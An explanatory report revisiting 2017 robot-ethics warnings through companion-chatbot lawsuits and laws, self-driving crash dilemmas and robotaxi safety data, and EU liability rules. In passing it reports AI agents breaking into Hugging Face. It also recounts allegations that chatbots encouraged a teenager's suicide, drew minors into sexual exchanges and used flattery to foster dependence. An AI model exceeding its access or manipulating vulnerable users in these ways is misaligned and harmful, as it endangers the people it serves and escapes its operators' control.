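Averages can also hide a small group of people who are badly affected. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That was more than a million people a week, or roughly 40 times the number of Pepper robots ever made. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own automatic classification of conversations, and attachment is not always harmful.

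### Deaths and lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. She alleged that he died by suicide as a result of long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Other families later sued too. Dupré reports that Garcia's case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the chatbots caused Setzer's death.

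Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), published on 12 October, the company said it was filing for bankruptcy and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits evidently hurt the company, but it had other difficulties, including the loss of its founders and dozens of employees to Google in 2024.

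During its bankruptcy, Character.AI planned to sell its users' conversations along with the rest of the business, and 42 attorneys general objected. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Parliament partly anticipated this problem in 2017, when it asked for special attention to robots that enter private spaces and can send out sensitive data.

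OpenAI faces more cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued the company over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it and had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight American states filed against the company on 14 October 2026. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, but they also cite flattery and the imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing some of the private plaintiffs, announced three further suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

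These are allegations, and the number of deaths cannot show whether they are true. Suppose that two million teenagers use a chatbot and that six in every 100,000 people their age die by suicide each year. About 120 users would then die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. To show that it contributed to a particular death, a family needs evidence about that person, such as messages in which the chatbot encouraged a suicide plan or advised against telling a parent. Even a full transcript can't show what the teenager would have done otherwise.

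### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, a company must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. By September, 12 states had passed laws of this kind, though several had yet to take effect. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 require disclosure and a self-harm procedure, and that ten add further protections for minors.

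California has already replaced its rules for minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026. Most of it applies from July 2027. Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that companies will have to determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. If they allow children, they must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, pay for independent audits, and switch off long-term memory and push notifications by default.

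Turning off a chatbot's memory directly weakens one cause of attachment, but it may conflict with protections for users in crisis. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require extra steps for users who repeatedly show signs of crisis, and a company can only recognise that the signs are repeated if it keeps some record of earlier ones. It could keep that record separate from the memory the chatbot uses in conversation.

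New York went further in October 2026. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post based on the bill, reports that companies may not offer twelve categories of "unsafe" features to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law also covers general-purpose chatbots, which makes sense if people become attached to those too.

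Ambrose (2026), who works at the technology think tank ITIF, doubts that these laws will help. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* argues that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and may cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. It is too early to say who is right, because the oldest of these laws have been in force for little more than a year.

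European law is closer to the wording of the 2017 resolution. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Earlier, in 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

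### Scoring the concern

The warning about attachment and the warning about sex robots need separate scores, because only the first has had a real test.

| Question | Attachment will harm vulnerable people | Sex robots will make people treat others worse |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm occur? | Partly | Cannot tell |
| Through the technology named? | No | Cannot tell |
| When expected? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
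| In proportion to attention? | No | No |
| Did the remedy fit? | Partly | Cannot tell |

The debate's warning about emotional attachment has partly come true. Attachment to machines is now common, and some people have clearly suffered from it, but the best trials find small or no average effects, and no court has yet established that a chatbot caused a death. If the families prove their cases, the warning will have fully come true. The debate focused on robots rather than chatbots, and this mattered because the definition Parliament wanted for smart robots would probably have left chatbots out.

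Parliament gave attachment half a sentence, while sex robots received far more press coverage than their sales justified. Both rows on attention therefore score "no", the first for too little attention and the second for too much. Warning signs were already visible, since the chatbot Xiaoice had more users in 2015 than all the social robots on sale combined.

Lawmakers have largely returned to the old remedies. Under Parliament's model licence for designers, robots should be identifiable as robots, and all 12 state laws require the equivalent for chatbots. Disclosure helps users who would otherwise be fooled, but most people who become attached to a chatbot already know it is one. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write ELIZA, and everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial knew they were using ChatGPT. Sparrow's objection about deception therefore doesn't apply to many of the people now at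 risk.

The American laws are closer to Parliament's position on special protection for vulnerable groups, though they concentrate on children and cover older or disabled people much less. The newer rules on memory, notifications and rewards for staying online regulate product design, which Parliament hardly considered. State legislators were responding to the deaths, and there is little sign that they took any of this from the robot ethicists.

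Richardson's claim about sex robots remains untested because few people bought them. The sexual harm now before the courts involves chatbots. The attorneys general in the Character.AI case say the conversations for sale include some in which AI characters drew children into explicit sexual exchanges.

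## Self-driving cars and the choice of whom to harm

The crash dilemma comes from a 1967 puzzle by the philosopher Philippa Foot about the driver of a runaway tram, who must either stay on a track with five workers or steer onto a track with one. Philosophers have since used variations of this case, usually called the trolley problem, to work out when someone may kill one person to save several. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus applied the problem to self-driving cars in *The New Yorker*, imagining one on a bridge that might have to risk its owner's life to save a bus full of children.

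A human driver in that position has no time to think, so few people would blame the driver for either outcome. But a carmaker has years to decide, and if its engineers write a rule for such cases, they have chosen in advance whom the car will endanger. If they write none, the outcome still depends on software they released. Many people therefore thought manufacturers and governments needed an answer before the cars went on sale.

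### What people said they wanted

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed almost 2,000 Americans about whom a self-driving car should harm. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 and published the results in *Science* the following year. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian.

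People were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with someone else, in some versions a relative. They still rated the sacrifice as moral, but on a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member, and 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without a law requiring cars to minimise deaths and 21 with one.

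Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might lead to more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. If, hypothetically, self-driving cars would save 1,000 lives a year and the law would save ten more, delaying the cars by just four days would cancel a year of the law's benefit.

The surveys asked people about a product that nobody could buy, so their answers are weak evidence about sales. The first driverless cars to reach the public in large numbers were robotaxis owned by companies, and someone hailing a ten-minute ride may not think about the car as a buyer would.

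The same three researchers then helped to build the Moral Machine, a website that went online in 2016 and became far better known. In each session, visitors saw 13 unavoidable accidents, such as a car with failed brakes heading for a crossing, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Awad and colleagues reported more than 2.3 million participants.

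The website varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. It mixed these factors in many combinations, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than the probability of sparing old ones, or roughly 75% against 25% in a straight choice between the two.

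Participants most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group that included Latin America. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

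These visitors chose to play an online game, so they are not a representative sample of their countries' populations. The researchers pointed out that visitors from countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to those of American visitors (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that the answers reflect real cultural differences, but it does not show that a country's website visitors think like its other citizens.

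### Objections to the dilemmas

The Moral Machine gave people no way to say that age or status should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about general policies instead and added an option to treat both groups equally. For example, participants could choose to save children, save elderly people or treat their lives the same. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. The exception was whether to save many people or few.

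This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the Moral Machine as a vote for ranking people. Equal treatment doesn't determine what the car should do when it can avoid only one group, since braking in a straight line and tossing a coin both treat people equally. But a government can require equal treatment by law without choosing between the two, and most people seem to want it to.

A popular preference may also be wrong. Participants spared dogs more often than criminals, which the transport researcher Noah Goodall called unethical in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the use of such dilemmas to test whether a machine makes the right decision, and reports that Awad described the experiment's purpose as purely descriptive. But in 2017 some of the website's creators used answers from 1.3 million visitors to build a program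 that chose between victims.

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, objected to the Moral Machine's choice of cases. In one of their own examples, a car can hit either a vehicle whose passenger is wearing a seat belt or one whose passenger is not. Hitting the belted passenger would probably save more lives but would punish someone for being careful. They argued that people do not really think a moral car must minimise deaths, so the conflict between moral cars and cars people will buy disappears. They blamed the Moral Machine for creating that conflict and feared it would delay safer cars.

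Furey and Hill offered no data showing that the Moral Machine website had put anyone off self-driving cars. The website cannot have created the conflict, because the 2015 surveys found it before the website existed, although those surveys used similar scenarios. Furey and Hill's claim that very few accidents resemble trolley problems was stronger.

The scenarios leave out braking, which is the best response to most emergencies. A tyre has limited grip, so a car that swerves hard has less left for slowing down. On a dry road, a car braking hard from 30 mph stops in about 11 metres once the brakes are on, and even if it cannot stop in time, it will hit more slowly. This is why the Moral Machine's example needed a brake failure. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios had no uncertainty about outcomes, whereas a real car's software has to work with probabilities.

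The better defence of the dilemmas is that they simplify a common problem. Awad and colleagues noted that even when harm is uncertain, a car must divide the risk among the people on the road. Bonnefon's team gave the example of a car that might swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, because its passenger is more likely to survive a crash than the rider is.

### How a car trades small risks

The software that chooses a self-driving car's path, called a planner, typically compares many possible paths several times a second. It scores each path by the estimated chance and severity of a collision, plus a penalty for delay or discomfort, and picks the one with the lowest score.

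In an invented example, a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road while a van approaches in the other lane. The engineers score a collision with the cyclist as 10 units of harm and one with the van as 2, because the people in the van have seat belts and a metal body around them. They score each second of delay as two millionths of a unit.

| Option | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Chance of hitting the van | Delay | Total cost, in millionths of a unit |
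|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 4 in a million | 1 in a million | None | 4 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 42 |
| Leave the cyclist more room | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | None | 1 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 22 |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0.1 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 4 seconds | 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 9.2 |

The car waits. If the engineers triple the penalty for delay, the total penalty for waiting becomes 25.2, and the car overtakes while leaving the cyclist more room. If they also score hitting the cyclist as no worse than hitting the van, at 2 units each, the totals are 10 for passing close, 14 for leaving more room and 24.4 for waiting, so the car passes close to the cyclist.

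On almost every trip nothing bad will happen, and nobody has chosen a victim. But over ten million such encounters, passing cyclists closely instead of leaving them more room would mean 30 more collisions with cyclists and 50 fewer with vans. The planner's scores therefore include a moral judgement about who should bear risk, and so does the weight given to a four-second delay. If the planner learns from recordings of driving, perhaps nobody has written these values down.

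The Moral Machine would not help much in deciding how long a passenger should wait to spare a cyclist a tiny risk, because its visitors chose between certain deaths.

### The German rules

Germany was the first country to issue official guidance on crash dilemmas. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission put human life above animals and property. It thought engineers could not program a standard answer to a true choice between lives, because too much depends on the situation. It also prohibited distinguishing between people by age or other personal features. It left open whether manufacturers could program cars to reduce the total number of injuries.

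The ban on using age conflicts with the Moral Machine's results, and Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash if a self-driving car sacrificed children. Bigman and Gray's findings make that conflict look smaller. Driving software can also be careful around children without valuing them more highly. Drivers slow down near a school because children run into the road, and software can slow down for the same reason.

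German legislators adopted much of the commission's approach in 2021, when they allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. Under the law, a vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering people, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law leaves open whether a car may endanger one person to save several. It also requires a human "technical supervisor", who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or switch off the vehicle.

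In the paragraphs on vehicles in its 2017 robotics resolution (24 to 29), the European Parliament did not discuss whom a self-driving car should harm in an unavoidable crash. It did raise a concern about how quickly a driver can take back control, which was closer to the cause of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car than the choice of whom to harm.

### What went wrong on the road

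On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 43 mph, and hard braking could have stopped it in less than 30 metres.

The software failed to brake because it kept reclassifying Herzberg, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to step in. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. The car's alarm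 sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The Moral Machine had asked millions of people whether a car should give less protection to someone crossing illegally. Uber's engineers had made a more basic mistake about the same group of people, by failing to plan for them. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. Madeleine Clare Elish had predicted this pattern of blame. (Who should pay for the damage is a separate question.)

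A robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, failed in a different way in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but struck her and stopped. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, as it was programmed to do. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software had not located the woman, and the car dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

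Cruise omitted the dragging from its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors disbanded the service in December 2024 (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

### When the cars call for help

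The largest failure at Waymo, Google's sister company and the leading American robotaxi operator, came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests had created a backlog.

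A small shortage of staff can cause a large backlog. If 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 40 a minute. They can handle 30 requests a minute without long delays, but at 60 a minute the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after 20 minutes 400 cars are waiting. The waiting cars also block other cars, so the jam spreads. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need less confirmation. This reduces the queue but also removes some human checks.

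Brooks counts three groups of people who help Waymo's cars: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who give the cars instructions, and gig workers who go out to do jobs such as shutting a door left open. He once had to stand in front of a Waymo three times to stop it from squeezing past a delivery lorry with a pallet sticking out. He suspects the car turned round only after a remote worker told it to.

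For this reason Brooks does not accept that the cars are truly driverless. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them at places of their choice in a major American city before 2032. By January 2025 he agreed that Waymo's service looked and felt like one, so his forecast holds only under his stricter definition of driverless. Waymo says remote staff give the car extra information in unusual situations, and cites an outside audit of the programme. Its safety page does not state how often the cars send requests for help.

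Some errors have little to do with staffing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA began checking in November 2026 whether the repair had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the check covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo had reported no collisions. According to Brooks, Waymo also cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

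### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Despite these failures, the crash data suggest that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The strongest independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower.

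Robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention, so for the comparison, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers. Crashes involving injury were 81% less common.

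Other researchers might have judged some crashes differently, and with only 64 crashes, chance alone could move the rate by about a quarter in either direction. Neither problem is big enough to explain a threefold difference. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. One bias probably works against Waymo, because human drivers often fail to report crashes they should, while the study counted every Waymo crash that seemed serious enough.

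The study cannot show whether other companies' cars are safe, because only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to run into the back of another vehicle, but only 40% less likely to have another vehicle run into them. A careful driver has less control over being hit by another vehicle.

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. The company compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities.

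| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

Waymo has an interest in looking safe, but it takes its crash counts from mandatory federal reports and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The figures exclude freeway driving, and none of the cities gets much snow. The comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo would compare less favorably with sober people driving new cars.

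Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. US roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and one or two more or fewer would greatly change the result.

The serious-injury figures give a rough idea of how much the crash dilemma could matter. Waymo's 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which means that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. Even if all three had been dilemmas, a perfect rule for choosing victims could have improved three outcomes at most, compared with the 55 crashes avoided.

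### Has any car used a dilemma rule?

No publicly documented crash has involved a car using a programmed rule to choose between victims. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no such crash would happen in his lifetime, meaning before 2050, and he kept that prediction when he reviewed his predictions in July 2026. In 2016 a Mercedes safety manager seemed to announce such a rule by telling a magazine that the company's cars would save the people inside, but Mercedes soon denied that it had made any such decision.

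Cases may have occurred even though none has been documented. Companies do not publish their planners, and crash reports do not normally list the paths that the software rejected. A planner's choice might also have looked to investigators like ordinary hard braking.

David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, goes further and calls the problem a myth. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports his argument that a self-driving car should, in theory, never reach a point where it cannot prevent an accident. The Cruise crash shows that this is too strong, because even a perfect planner cannot foresee every person whom another car throws into its path. Even then, braking may be the car's only sensible option.

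### Scoring the concern

The crash dilemma involves a narrow claim that self-driving cars will have to choose whom to harm and a broader claim that their software will divide risk unfairly.

| Question | Cars will have to choose whom to kill or injure | Cars will divide risk unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm occur? | No | Cannot tell |
| Through the technology named? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
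| When expected? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| In proportion to attention? | No | No |
| Did the remedy fit? | No | Cannot tell |

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to test the narrow claim fairly, at least on city streets. The warning probably didn't prevent dilemma crashes by prompting new rules, because the American cities where Waymo drives have no equivalent of the German rule and still have no known crashes of this kind. Nobody gave a date for the harm, but Awad and colleagues expected the cars themselves "soon", as did the industry. Brooks lists 20 forecasts that executives made around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true.

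The broader claim that self-driving cars distribute risk among people deserves more credit, because all driving software does this. So far Waymo's cars do not seem to protect passengers at other people's expense, since injuries to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than injuries overall. But we can't tell from these totals whether the cars drive less carefully around some pedestrians than others, and other companies publish too little data for anyone to check their cars.

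The Moral Machine experiment, which collected forty million decisions about crashes in which someone was sure to die, drew attention away from that question and from the ordinary engineering behind actual injuries. Reliable braking and an attentive safety driver might have saved Herzberg. The German rule against weighing people by their characteristics would not have helped, because her characteristics played no part in the software's failure.

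## Electronic persons, liability and robot rights

When a machine injures someone, the law must decide who pays. Whether the machine has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake and can be wronged, is a separate question. A victim can sue a company, although nobody thinks it feels pain, and people can wrong a newborn baby, who cannot owe anyone damages. The debate about robots often confused the two questions, partly because "person" is the usual word in both.

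### Why Parliament thought the old rules would fail

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution addressed who should pay when a robot causes harm. In recitals AB to AI, Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool in someone's hands. Existing law could make a manufacturer, owner or user pay if that person could have foreseen and avoided the robot's harmful behaviour. But a robot that learns from its own experience will sometimes do things that nobody foresaw. Parliament concluded that the traditional rules would then not identify anyone who had to pay.

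The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described a similar "responsibility gap" in 2004. His argument was mainly that it seems unfair to blame people for something they could neither predict nor control. But compensation doesn't require blame. In many countries a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Parliament itself acknowledged that manufacturers, owners and users could be strictly liable for what a robot did, so a victim could sue the manufacturer even if nobody had foreseen the accident.

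Parliament also misdescribed the law it wanted to change when it stated that the EU's rules on defective products could cover only a robot's manufacturing defects. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a badly designed product can also be defective. Parliament was right that victims had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when a machine has changed its own behaviour.

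The recitals do not mention two defences in the 1985 directive that would have supported Parliament's case better. Producers escape liability if the defect probably arose after they put the product into circulation, or if scientific knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover it. A manufacturer might try both defences if a robot learned dangerous behaviour in its owner's home.

### The options in paragraph 59

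Parliament asked the Commission to consider several solutions, most of them borrowed from car insurance. Producers or owners of certain robots would have to insure them, and a compensation fund would pay victims when no insurance covered the damage. Each robot would have a number in a public register, so that an injured person could look up its fund. Parliament also raised the possibility of limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund or jointly bought insurance.

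The last option, electronic persons, was the one that made headlines. Parliament suggested it only for "the long run" and did not explain where a robot would get the money to pay for damage.

Press coverage gave the idea of electronic persons more weight than Parliament did. In paragraph 56, Parliament said that responsibility must, for the time being, lie with a human, and that the longer someone had trained a robot, the more responsible they should be. The annex, where Parliament set out the law it wanted, does not mention electronic persons.

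### The case against electronic persons

In March 2018 the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject the idea, as RENFORCE Blog (2018) recounts. Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 signatories from robotics, law, medicine and ethics, while UP' Magazine reported 220. The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they also accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how much they can teach themselves.

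The signatories argued that making a robot a legal person could conflict with human rights law. This is a good objection to giving robots the rights of human beings, but Parliament had suggested only a duty to pay for damage. Legislators can create duties and rights separately, as they do for companies.

Their comparison with companies was more damaging. A company has people who represent and direct it. A robot that nobody directs has no one to answer a summons or decide to settle a claim on its behalf, and if somebody does direct it, the victim could sue that person instead.

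The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had published a fuller argument in 2017. They accepted that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, citing a river in New Zealand, but worried about what would happen when a victim tried to collect compensation. They pointed to the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to control the world price of tin and ran out of money when the price collapsed. English courts treated the council as a legal person in its own right, so its creditors could not recover their money from the states that created it.

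An electronic person could protect a manufacturer in the same way. The manufacturer would put a fixed sum into the robot's account, and when the money ran out the victim would have nobody left to sue. Courts can sometimes hold the people who benefit from an artificial person liable in its place, but they rarely do. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant added that the law's other ways of dealing with people who cannot pay, including prison, would not work on a robot.

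Parliament never said that a robot's liability would replace its maker's, so a defender of electronic persons could argue that the law might require generous insurance and leave the manufacturer liable as well. But if the insurer or the manufacturer ends up paying, it is hard to see what the robot's legal status adds.

The less famous option, limited liability for those who contributed to a fund, most clearly offered manufacturers protection. It is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, where Parliament insisted that victims should not receive less compensation merely because a "non-human agent" had harmed them.

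### How European law changed

The Commission appointed an expert group in May 2018, and it reported in November 2019. CR-online's *Expert Group on Liability + New Techn* (2019) summarises the group's view that robots did not need legal personality, because existing people or organisations could answer for any harm. Inside Privacy notes from the same report that an autonomous system would need funds of its own. The group preferred smaller changes, such as shifting the burden of proof from the victim to the company if the company had failed to log what its system did.

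*The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, an academic critique, objects to the group's "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood and its limited treatment of compulsory insurance.

Parliament then reversed its position. In October 2020 it adopted a resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The resolution said that any reform should start by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience", and it proposed making the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. CDSL's *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, which quotes the passage on legal personality, criticises Parliament for patching the old framework.

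The Commission took a different approach in September 2022, when it proposed two directives. One, which became law in 2024, replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. It will apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims in which victims had to prove that someone was at fault. It would have made causation easier to prove and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that it cited "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. In May,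 Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission gave formal notice of the withdrawal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The withdrawal matters because the new product rules cover only some kinds of harm. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), people can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these limits with the growing use of AI agents to handle money. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from an AI agent, and they will not be able to recover those losses under the directive.

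The directive counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as injury, which could matter for people harmed by companion chatbots. It treats software as a product but excludes information, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous reply is a defect in the software or information that the user should not have trusted.

Some members of the European Parliament want to fill these gaps. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialists and Greens called for new legislation. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability law to cover testing and development too. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new product directive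 compensates only individuals, not companies such as Hugging Face.

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also raises the problem of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system. The new directive deals with part of this. If a manufacturer builds a defective AI component into its product, an injured person can claim full compensation from either the manufacturer or the component's maker, and the two companies can dispute afterwards how to divide the cost.

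Even the new product rules may take effect late in some countries, since each member state has to write them into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

### One injury under three sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows the practical differences. A household robot carries laundry and learns its way around its owner's home, and the manufacturer regularly updates its software. After eight months, the robot has learned to save time by cutting across the landing, and it knocks its owner down the stairs. Her losses total €41,300: €40,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, €400 for a laptop destroyed in the fall, and €900 to recover her family photographs from it.

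| | 1985 directive | New directive | Electronic person with a €25,000 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does she sue? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The robot |
| What must she prove? | The defect, the damage and the link between them | The same, but with access to evidence and sometimes a presumption in her favour | Probably only that the robot caused the damage |
| Does it matter that the robot learned the habit after the sale? | Yes, this may defeat her claim | No, if the manufacturer still controls the software | Probably not |
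| How much can she recover? | €40,000 | €41,300 | €25,000 |

Under the 1985 directive, she has to show that the robot was defective, but the manufacturer holds the data that would explain why the robot cut the corner. Even if she succeeds, the manufacturer can argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the robot. She can best answer that a robot able to learn such a habit was unsafe from the start, and a court might or might not agree. The laptop falls below a €500 threshold for property damage, and the directive has no provision for lost data. National law might give her another route if she can prove the manufacturer was careless.

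The new directive changes the argument at each step. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she only needs to show that a defect was likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption that there was one. The directive also removes the threshold for property damage and lets her claim the cost of recovering private data.

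Under the new rules, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if software under its control caused it. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may remove this defence for some products. Manufacturers of learning systems will probably use it often, because their engineers can truthfully say that they did not know what the system would learn. The directive's test is stricter, because it depends on what the most advanced knowledge available would have revealed, not on what the company knew.

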